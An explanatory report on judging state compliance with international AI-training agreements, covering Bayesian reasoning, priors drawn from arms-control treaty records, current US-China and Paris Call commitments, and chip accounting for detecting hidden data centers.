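# Judging compliance with AI agreements: why the analysis is prone to particular errors

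## What a compliance judgment is and how it can go wrong

A compliance judgment is a conclusion about whether a party to an agreement is meeting its obligations. Governments have made such judgments for decades about nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons. An international agreement to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would require them too, because each party would want to know whether its rivals were complying, and a rival that was cheating would try to hide it.

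Many designs for such an agreement focus on training, the computation that produces an AI model or improves an existing one. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. These chips fill large buildings, use a lot of power and come from a small number of suppliers, so outsiders can observe training more easily than, say, a new idea about algorithms. Compute refers both to the capacity of these chips and to the total calculation that a training run uses. Analysts count the calculation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often express capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can do the work of 1,000 of those chips. An agreement may set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which it bans training runs or requires them to be declared or monitored.

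### From monitoring to a finding

Monitoring is the collection of data. Parties share some data by consent, such as usage logs from a declared facility (a data center that a party has reported and opened to monitoring). Other data come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used without entering the other party's territory. Analysis then turns the data into a claim about conduct, for example that a building houses a certain number of chips and that those chips have carried out a training run above the threshold. A finding of noncompliance is an official conclusion, by a state or a treaty body, that a party has broken its obligations. Whoever issues one has decided that the remaining doubt is small enough to act on, a decision that requires more than analysis.

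The test-ban talks of early 1963 show how far apart these stages can be. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have given some assurance, but they would also have created new opportunities for espionage. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and no technical expert had derived either one from the instruments. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks.

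An AI agreement would involve the same bargain, probably in a harder form. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use the same facts to learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing capacity and how its best laboratory organizes its work. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws here on the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to verify compliance also exposes the inspected party's secrets. A party that fears exposure restricts its data, which leaves inspectors less sure that it is complying, so they demand more access. Better analytical software may make this worse, because software that can find a hidden training run in power records can also find legitimate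 secrets. Analysts should therefore expect incomplete evidence from honest parties as well as from cheats, and a refusal to hand something over is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

The chain can end in two kinds of error. A false alarm is a judgment that a party has broken an agreement when it has not. A missed violation occurs when a party is breaking the agreement but analysts either judge that it is complying or reach no judgment, for example because they are waiting for one more satellite pass.

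Either error can begin at any stage. A covert project, meaning prohibited AI development that a party hides from the others, may be out of reach of every sensor. Analysts may mistake a commercial data center for a secret one. Or a government may decline to announce a finding that its analysts support, because the announcement would wreck a trade negotiation. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof produces fewer false alarms but more missed violations, and a looser standard does the reverse, so the right standard depends on how much harm each error would do. Better evidence, or better reasoning about it, can reduce both errors at once.

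### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a judgment. In its odds form it reads:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a violation, divided by its probability if there is none.

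Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts put the probability that a state is running a covert project at 5%, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Satellite images then show a new electrical substation and heavy cooling equipment at an industrial site where the state has declared no data center. The analysts estimate that their search would find such a site 60% of the time if there were a covert project and 10% of the time if there were not, since ordinary factories also need power and cooling. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 19, a probability of about 24%. Although the evidence is six times as likely under cheating as under compliance, the state is still about three times as likely to be complying as not.

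A second team that starts from 30% and accepts the same likelihood ratio for the same images would arrive at odds of 18 to 7, or 72%. The two teams could argue about the substation for weeks without noticing that they disagree only about their starting probabilities.

The same arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. If the search would come up empty in 40% of cases with a covert project and in 90% of cases without one, the likelihood ratio is 4/9, and the probability of a covert project falls from 5% to a little over 2%. If the search were so weak that it would come up empty 90% of the time whether or not a project existed, the ratio would be 1 and the empty result would leave the probability at 5%.

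Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given whether a violation occurred. A thermal image that shows heat coming off the new cooling equipment adds very little to a photograph of that equipment, because a busy factory would also produce the heat. Counting the image as another factor of 6 would raise the probability of a violation from 24% to about 65%, even though it is nearly the same observation as the photograph.

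### The classic failures

Analysts seldom write such calculations down, and when they do, the inputs are still judgments. The rule is most useful for locating mistakes, and two books describe the common ones. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied cognitive psychology to the analyst's work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), and the political scientist Robert Jervis examined two American intelligence failures in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010).

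Neglecting base rates distorts the prior. A base rate is how often something occurs in a relevant group of cases, and people tend to forget it once they have a vivid report. In one of Heuer's exercises, a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian jet in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese. Most people believe the pilot, although the attacker was more likely Vietnamese.

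Analysts distort the likelihood ratio when they fit evidence to a favored hypothesis. If they suspect cheating, they gather observations that cheating would explain and forget to ask whether compliance would explain them equally well. Heuer's remedy was to compare competing hypotheses side by side and look hardest for evidence against each.

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that others think as we do, can distort both terms of the rule. Heuer gives the example of American analysts who in 1977 dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. They had reasoned from what they themselves would want in South Africa's position.

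People misread absence of evidence in two opposite ways. Some treat a search that found nothing as proof of innocence, even when the search was unlikely to find anything. Others treat it as proof of skilled concealment, as American analysts did with Iraq in 2002. Under the second reading, no result could ever clear the suspect. That contradicts the rules of probability, because if finding a site raises the probability of a violation, failing to find one must lower it, even if only slightly.

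Jervis also warned that careful analysts with poor evidence may still reach the wrong conclusion, and that the main benefit of their care may be that they hold it less confidently.

### What states have agreed by December 2026

In early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limited AI training. Governments had issued declarations, set up channels for talks and reached at least one spoken understanding, and researchers had written detailed proposals.

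The United States and China have so far only talked about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the meeting, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

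The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks in the same sentence of human involvement in "any military decisions" and of a bar on autonomy for "major military actions". Those are different rules, so an analyst could not tell from them whether a drone that chose and struck a single truck without human approval would be a breach. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but does not mention the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) observed on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed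 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training.

The rules that do restrict China's compute are American export controls, which the United States sets by itself. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, to include chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Enforcing such controls gives officials practice in tracing chips, but China has made no promise under them that it could breach.

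The signers of the Paris Call of November 9, 2026 are listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They include nine heads of state or government, among them those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China are not on the list. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Verification is among the text's urgent priorities, but the text contains no compute threshold, no inspections of states and no procedure for a finding of noncompliance. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The complaint is fair when it comes to judging compliance,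 because a signer that turned an evaluator away could answer that access had not been appropriate.

Some governments want to go further. In September, 22 leaders and ministers, again none from the United States or China, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

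Researchers have worked on what such verification might involve. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow reporting and independent audit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, begin with the earlier step of turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others.

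### Two reference agreements

Two designs show the range of what an agreement might demand. The stricter comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (a small cluster, worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside monitored facilities.

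An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that practical rate, sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A single cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore reach the monitored range quickly, but it could not reach the banned range in any useful time unless its owner linked it to others.

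Daley describes a narrower agreement between the same two countries. Each would declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of compute on covered chips. Such a run would be illegal only if a party failed to declare it or kept monitors away. The agreement aims to let development continue while giving each side enough warning to avoid surprise. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested noncompliance, it would request managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions).

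| | Scher and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress toward superintelligence | Give each side warning of the other's large runs |
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | Declaration and monitoring above a threshold still to be set; no ceiling |
| Hardware | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities | Records from operators of large clusters; no limit on ownership |
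| Research | Restrictions on work that advances frontier AI or endangers verification | None |
| Checking | A technical body, alongside each state's own intelligence | A joint secretariat, alongside other monitoring |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions and visa bans, up to disruption of the project | Consequences agreed in advance, such as more inspections or loss of market access |

The same discovery can mean different things under the two designs. Suppose inspectors find 200 H100s in an unreported warehouse. Under the MIRI draft, the warehouse is itself a violation, so little analysis remains. Under the warning agreement, the chips may be legal, and analysts still have to show that somebody used them for an undeclared run above the threshold. The stricter MIRI draft is easier to judge in this respect, but its restrictions on research make judgment harder, because a forbidden advance in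 algorithms may exist only in the heads and notebooks of a few people. To detect such research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which would make this easier. Inspectors would also check permitted medium-sized runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that forbidden research had taken place.

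Different forms of evasion require different work from analysts. Daley treats a clandestine cluster as a detection problem. A run that its owner splits among several firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution, because every part may be visible and lawful while only the sum crosses the threshold. Efficiency gains raise a separate difficulty, since they can let a party stay below the threshold and still obtain the capability it was meant to prevent. An analyst who reports compliance in that case has made neither error, even though the agreement has failed.

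Neither design is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that political will is lacking and that advances in AI would weaken their scheme. The warning agreement is based on an assumption, made without any attempt at proof, that both governments would rather have warning than secrecy.

### What AI adds to the old problems

Five features of AI sharpen the failures that Heuer and Jervis described.

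1. No state has yet broken a binding limit on AI training, because none has existed, so analysts have no direct base rate of cheating from which to start.
2. Chips and data centers are dual-use, serving permitted and prohibited purposes alike, so much of what analysts observe will fit whichever hypothesis they already favor.
3. Outsiders must often infer the size of a training run from indirect traces such as power use and chip purchases, so a search that finds nothing may say little about whether a run took place.
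4. Much of the knowledge needed to interpret the evidence belongs to a few companies, whose staff have commercial interests in the answer and may assume that foreign rivals work as they do.
5. A violator may finish training and copy the model before an investigation ends, which leaves analysts little time to test a first impression.

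## Setting a starting probability without past violations to count

Analysts need a prior before they can apply Bayes' rule, and their choice can reverse the finding. Suppose three analysts study unexplained power use at an industrial site and agree that such power use is ten times as likely if the state is running a covert project as if it is not. Their priors for a covert project are 1%, 10% and 40%. After updating, their probabilities are about 9%, 53% and 87%. The analyst who started at 1% would keep the site on a watch list, while the one who started at 40% would want to confront the government. Moving the first analyst from 1% to 87% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 660, and satellite observations rarely provide evidence that strong.

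Analysts of an AI agreement can't set a starting probability the way an insurer would, by counting past claims, because they have no past violations to count. They must instead borrow a figure from other treaties, derive one from statistical rules for events that have not yet happened, or ask experts.

### The record of other treaties

Nuclear safeguards offer the longest record. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six states that the agency has formally found in noncompliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Six is 3.3% of the 182 states that, according to the IAEA, had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024. These agreements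 cover all of a state's nuclear material.

The count of six is uncertain because, as Carlson points out, the IAEA and its members have never settled on a definition of noncompliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases because it includes South Korea and Egypt, whose cases each closed after a single report. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* also treats those two as noncompliance in all but name. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, goes by conduct instead of official findings and lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties to the NPT, including South Korea and Yugoslavia but not Romania or Egypt.

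Iran also complicates the count. The IAEA's board found it in noncompliance again on June 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and once more in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An analyst who wants to know how many states cheat should still count Iran once. A finding also does not always mean that inspectors have found a secret program. Safeguards agreements let the board report a state when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, after Iran had refused inspectors access to sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Iran may be hiding a weapons project, but the vote does not establish that one exists.

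The conventions on biological and chemical weapons show lower rates. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* lists 187 parties to the biological convention and 193 to the chemical one. According to the association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, at least two states broke the biological ban: the Soviet Union, which kept up an enormous program after ratifying, and Iraq, then a signatory. Under the chemical convention, Albania joined in 1994 but did not admit to having 16 metric tons of mustard agent until 2003, and international investigators found Syria's government responsible for chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017.

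| Record | Parties | States counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards: formal findings | 182 | 6 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear safeguards: with South Korea and Egypt | 182 | 8 | 4.4% |
| NPT: pursued nuclear weapons as a party | about 182 | 7 | 3.8% |
| Biological convention: established breaches | 187 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Chemical convention: established breaches | 193 | 2 | 1.0% |

Counting accusations would raise the figures in the last two rows. In 2024 the US State Department accused North Korea and Russia of maintaining offensive biological programs, and Russia and Iran of violating the chemical convention. But accusations are a poor substitute for established breaches. Inspectors found nothing to support two decades of allegations about a Libyan biological program. In 1998 the United States bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that it suspected of making chemical weapons, and independent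 experts then found no trace of weapons precursors in the soil. Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, concluded that 18 countries had never had a biological program and that 23 had, probably had or possibly had one.

Even with a perfect count of violators, the analyst would have to choose what to divide it by. Each share in the table is the proportion of states that have ever broken their promise, but a compliance judgment is about whether a state is breaking it now. If the six violators in the safeguards record had each cheated for ten years out of fifty, the probability that a state picked at random was cheating in a random year would be only about 0.7%. But many of the 182 states have little or no nuclear material, and if only 60 had the means to cheat, six violators would make up 10% of them. (The durations and the figure of 60 are invented.) With a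 likelihood ratio of 10, a starting probability of 0.7% leads to a posterior probability of 6%, and a starting probability of 10% leads to 53%.

The safeguards record also contains almost no evidence about the states that matter most for AI. The United States and China are among the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only selected facilities there, under voluntary agreements.

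### Undiscovered and deterred cheating

A record of violations includes only those that someone discovered. The Soviet biological weapons program ran through the 1970s and 1980s, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in January 1992. An analyst counting admitted breaches in 1985 would therefore have found none. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts how defectors exposed the program.

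Nuclear inspectors did little better at first. Of Baker's seven states, they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. Early inspections caught only North Korea, by revealing that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Iraq's program was discovered because Iraq lost a war. If outsiders eventually discover half of all violators, six known cases imply twelve real ones, and the estimate rises from 3.3% to 6.6%. Nobody can check whether half is the right share, because undiscovered cases can't be counted.

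Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know of it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The point about new leaders would apply to AI too, but the one about deterrence and prestige is weaker there, because a government could use a secretly trained model for intelligence work or weapons research without telling anyone.

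The rate of cheating also depends on how good the other side's monitoring appears to be. Let *d* be the probability of detection as a government sees it, *G* its gain from cheating undetected and *L* its loss if caught. Cheating pays on average if

*(1 − d) × G > d × L*, which is the same as *d < G / (G + L)*.

If the loss from being caught would be three times the gain from success, a government that weighs only expected gains and losses will cheat when it believes the risk of detection is below 25%. Real governments differ in what they stand to gain and how much risk they accept, so there would be no single threshold for all of them, but better monitoring should still lower the rate of cheating.

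The nuclear record fits this account. Negotiators designed comprehensive safeguards around declared facilities, and most of the states that then sought a bomb relied on undeclared ones. In the late 1990s states began to adopt Additional Protocols, which give inspectors wider access. Iran is the only known case Baker finds since then of a state pursuing a weapons program with both kinds of agreement in force. That record is short, and states with less to hide may be more willing to accept inspection, so the record cannot prove that the protocols deterred anyone.

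Lumping treaties together mixes very different conditions. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. The biological convention scored 18.82 and START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the decimals mean little, but the gap is wide under any sensible weighting. An analyst who uses the biological convention's violation rate for a closely inspected AI agreement is likely to start too high, because the convention's verification is much weaker. That rate may also leave out breaches that nobody found, which would make the starting probability too low, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

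### Statistical rules for events never observed

Once an AI agreement is in force, it will begin to build a record of its own. Statisticians have two simple rules for a record that contains no events. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the probability that an event will occur in the next trial as

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*,

where *n* is the number of trials so far and *s* the number in which the event occurred. It assumes that before the first trial every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no events in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly *3/n*, so any rate above that would have produced at least one event with a probability of 95% or more.

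Laplace's rule and the rule of three are less useful the newer an agreement is, although analysts will need them most at the start. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, each party's conduct in each year can count as one trial. After ten years without a violation there have been 20 trials, so Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or 4.5% per party per year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15%. After only one year there have been two trials, so Laplace's rule gives 25% and the rule of three gives an impossible 150% (the exact formula gives 78%). On the day the agreement takes effect, Laplace's rule gives 50% and the rule of three gives no limit.

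Both rules assume that somebody would have noticed a violation. If monitoring would catch only half of all violations, the upper limit after ten clean years doubles from 15% to 30%. The rules also treat the trials as independent, but a government that decides to cheat will probably do so for several years running. A new leader or a breakthrough in AI could also change the rate suddenly.

A more sensible version starts from the record of other treaties instead of assuming that all rates are equally plausible. Suppose analysts judge from that record that a violation would occur in about 1 party-year in 30, and give that judgment the weight of 30 observed party-years. After 20 clean party-years, the estimate becomes 1 in 50, or 2%, instead of Laplace's 4.5%. This approach gives a usable figure on the first day, and the figure depends more on observed behavior as the agreement continues. Its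 weakness is that the starting figure and its weight are still matters of opinion.

### Asking experts

In a formal elicitation, an organizer asks specialists for probabilities separately, has them compare their reasons, lets them revise and then combines the answers. Specialists can take account of things that no treaty record contains, such as a government's fear of falling behind. But the conclusion can depend on how the answers are combined. If three specialists answer 1%, 10% and 40%, the plain average is 17%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 8%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a violation would raise the first figure to 67% and the second to 48%, so the choice of method would determine whether the panel judged a violation more likely than not.

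Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, experts on cheating under AI agreements would not find out for years, if ever. Those collecting the experts' estimates can test them on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but these questions would have to come from other subjects, and skill there may not carry over. It helps to ask separately whether the government wants to cheat, whether it has the means and whether it could keep a project secret. Evidence can then constrain at least some of the answers. For example, estimates of chip smuggling can constrain the answer about means.

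### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

Seismologists who monitor nuclear tests have a great advantage over analysts of AI. As Daley notes, they can measure how often their methods raise false alarms. The earth produces thousands of earthquakes a year, which register on the same instruments as explosions but are not violations. Seismologists can compare these signals with those of announced tests and count how often a method confuses the two at a given strength.

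Joint trials gave rival governments a shared set of such measurements, so they could see how the methods performed before they agreed on a ban. An international body called the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Baker reports that the resulting network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Six detections are weak evidence by themselves, because a system that missed 39% of tests would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six. Confidence in the network comes from the far larger catalog of earthquakes and earlier explosions.

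Even in the test-ban case, the known rates had limits. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and there was little data on how well this would hide a test. According to Daley, opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Seismometers also could not measure the probability that Moscow would decide to cheat. Scientists did know how often innocent events look suspicious, but nobody has yet compiled a comparable catalog for data centers.

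### Are the treaty records good enough?

A forecaster might object that this sets too high a standard for a reference class. Every case is unique in some respect, and people who start from a rough historical rate usually do better than those who start from a story about the case at hand. Baker gives grounds for using the nuclear record in particular, since AI agreements, like nuclear ones, would cover both governments and companies, protect secrets, face well-funded adversaries and require inventories of dual-use equipment.

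An analyst can test the objection by checking whether different reasonable classes lead to the same finding. A low estimate could count only Syria under the chemical convention, which gives 1 in 193, or 0.5%. A high estimate could use treaties between two great powers. Baker identifies three with extensive verification, all between Washington and Moscow. The only alleged secret, serious violation of these was a banned Russian missile, which the United States complained about 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect. Three treaties with two parties each make six cases, so the rate is 1 in 6, or 17%.

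| Strength of the evidence | Posterior from a prior of 0.5% | Posterior from a prior of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio 1/10 (points to compliance) | 0.05% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio 10 | 5% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio 1,000 | 84% | 99.5% |

The objection holds when the evidence is very strong or points toward compliance, because both analysts then favor the same conclusion. When the likelihood ratio is 10, the choice of reference class determines which conclusion each analyst favors. Most evidence about AI is likely to fall in this middle range because so much of the equipment is dual-use.

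The treaty records are still useful because they make it hard to defend a prior of 40%, or one in ten thousand, for a party about which nothing specific is known. If an analyst wants to start at 40% because of something this particular government has done, that conduct is evidence and should enter through the likelihood ratio, where colleagues can challenge it and nobody will count it twice. Analysts should also choose their reference classes before any suspicion arises, because someone who already distrusts a great power can always find one that supports the suspicion. For instance, one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention ran a huge illegal program, so using the depositaries as the reference class gives a prior of 33%.

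### Measuring how often honest parties look guilty

States cannot find out by experiment how often governments cheat, but they can measure how often compliant behavior produces suspicious evidence. That rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and a good estimate of it would narrow disagreements that the prior does not settle.

Nuclear safeguards show how common unresolved questions can be among complying states. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 of them, or 45%, the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Some of those evaluations were open simply because the work was unfinished. If nearly all of the 61 were complying, then about 45% of complying states had an open evaluation, and the likelihood ratio for an open evaluation could be at most about 2.2, even if every cheating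 state had one. An analyst who did not know how common open evaluations were might mistake one for strong evidence of cheating.

For AI, the parties could start with a trial period in which they exchange data and answer queries but face no penalties. Analysts would record each anomaly, such as a gap in a usage log, chips missing from an inventory or a surge in power use, along with its eventual explanation. The most useful records would come from facilities known to comply, such as a government's own data centers or sites where outside monitors can see all the work. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would create another source of these records, because it allows medium-sized training runs under monitoring.

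Suppose 50 such facilities keep records for a year, and 30 of the resulting 600 facility-months contain an anomaly serious enough to prompt an inquiry. The innocent rate is then 5% a month, and a country with 200 declared facilities should expect about ten inquiries a month without any cheating. To learn how often a real violation would trigger the same alarm, the parties could stage undeclared runs at cooperating sites. If analysts flag 15 of 20 month-long staged runs, the detection rate is 75% and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 15. With numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 27, but guesses from three analysts would probably vary much more.

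Daley proposes that laboratories, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists take part in joint tests of this kind. They would agree in advance on which evasion methods to test, disclose their funding, have others repeat the work and publish the uncertainty along with the result. A trusted panel would handle the tests whose details could help a cheat avoid detection.

These precautions would not remove all bias. Facilities that volunteer for a trial probably keep tidier records than the rest, which would make the innocent rate look too low and later anomalies seem like stronger evidence of a violation than they are. People who stage a hidden run at a cooperating site may also be less inventive than a government that has spent years planning one, so the detection rate would look too high. Both errors inflate the likelihood ratio and make false alarms more likely. The rates would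 also go out of date, since new chips and training methods change what normal operation looks like. Daley therefore wants short cycles of testing that the parties can revise, and suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones before any treaty exists.

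## Deciding whether missing chips or a suspicious building mean a hidden data center

Unless an insider talks, analysts will usually suspect hidden computing capacity because a country's chips add up to fewer than expected, or because someone notices an undeclared building that looks like a data center. Analysts can estimate from a shortfall how many chips to look for, but not where they are. If they start from a building, they know where to look but can't see from outside what it contains. Even in a country that is hiding nothing, careless bookkeeping will produce many shortfalls, and ordinary industry will produce many buildings that look like data centers.

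### When the chip accounts do not balance

Chip accounting borrows from nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors compare a state's declared stocks with measurements on site, as Baker describes. For chips the sum would be

*shortfall = opening stock + deliveries − recorded departures − chips counted*,

where departures include exports, scrap and failures. Perfect records in an honest country would give a shortfall of zero. Real records contain mistakes, so analysts need to know how large a shortfall the mistakes alone tend to produce.

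Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country owns a million chips and that errors in its accounts have a standard deviation of 10,000 chips, or 1%. Inspectors find a shortfall of 15,000. An honest country would show a shortfall at least that large about 7% of the time. A shortfall of 15,000 is only about 2.7 times as likely if the country hid 10,000 chips as if it hid none, so finding one would raise a 5% prior probability that it hid them to about 12%. To detect a diversion of 10,000 chips 95% of the time while falsely flagging only 5% of honest accounts, inspectors would have to cut the standard deviation to about 3,000 chips, or 0.3%.

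An innocent shortfall can be much larger than outsiders expect. In 1994 the public learned that inspectors could not fully verify the whereabouts of about 70 kilograms of plutonium at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. The IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms, so the discrepancy was enough for eight or nine bombs. The operator and the IAEA maintained that the powder had stuck to the insides of the sealed boxes where machines handled it, and nobody found evidence of diversion. The operator spent about two years, and reportedly some $100 million, cleaning out the equipment and recovering plutonium. By late 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to under 10 kilograms, still roughly one bomb's worth.

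Powder kept sticking to the equipment at Tokai, so the error always ran in the same direction and the shortfall grew year after year. An analyst who treated each year's growth as independent evidence of diversion would have become nearly certain of a violation that had not happened. Chip accounts could show a similar growing shortfall if data centers regularly scrapped broken chips without recording it.

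Chips are easier to account for than powder in that they are separate objects with serial numbers. But millions of them would already have been sold and scattered when an agreement began. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how far outsiders can trace them, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

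The limit holds only if the known owners are honest. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, which leaves about 12.7 million with a known owner but no known address. One of these companies could run a covert project for its government with chips that outsiders had already counted as traced.

Even so, the missing 85% is weak evidence of concealment, because it depended on how much searching one small research group had done. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates the 15% figure to November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch's coverage had reached 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch had kept searching in the meantime and had begun to look further outside the United States.

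A discrepancy at a single company can look more damning without proving that chips were smuggled. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. A gap of 50,000 chips, or 37%, is hard to blame on clerical error, but chips can also be in storage, in transit or at a site that the inspectors did not visit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, includes the case among its allegations but allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

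### Estimating a stock that nobody can count

That study gives the most detailed public estimate of how many chips have been smuggled past a control system. It estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity and about 3% of the world's.

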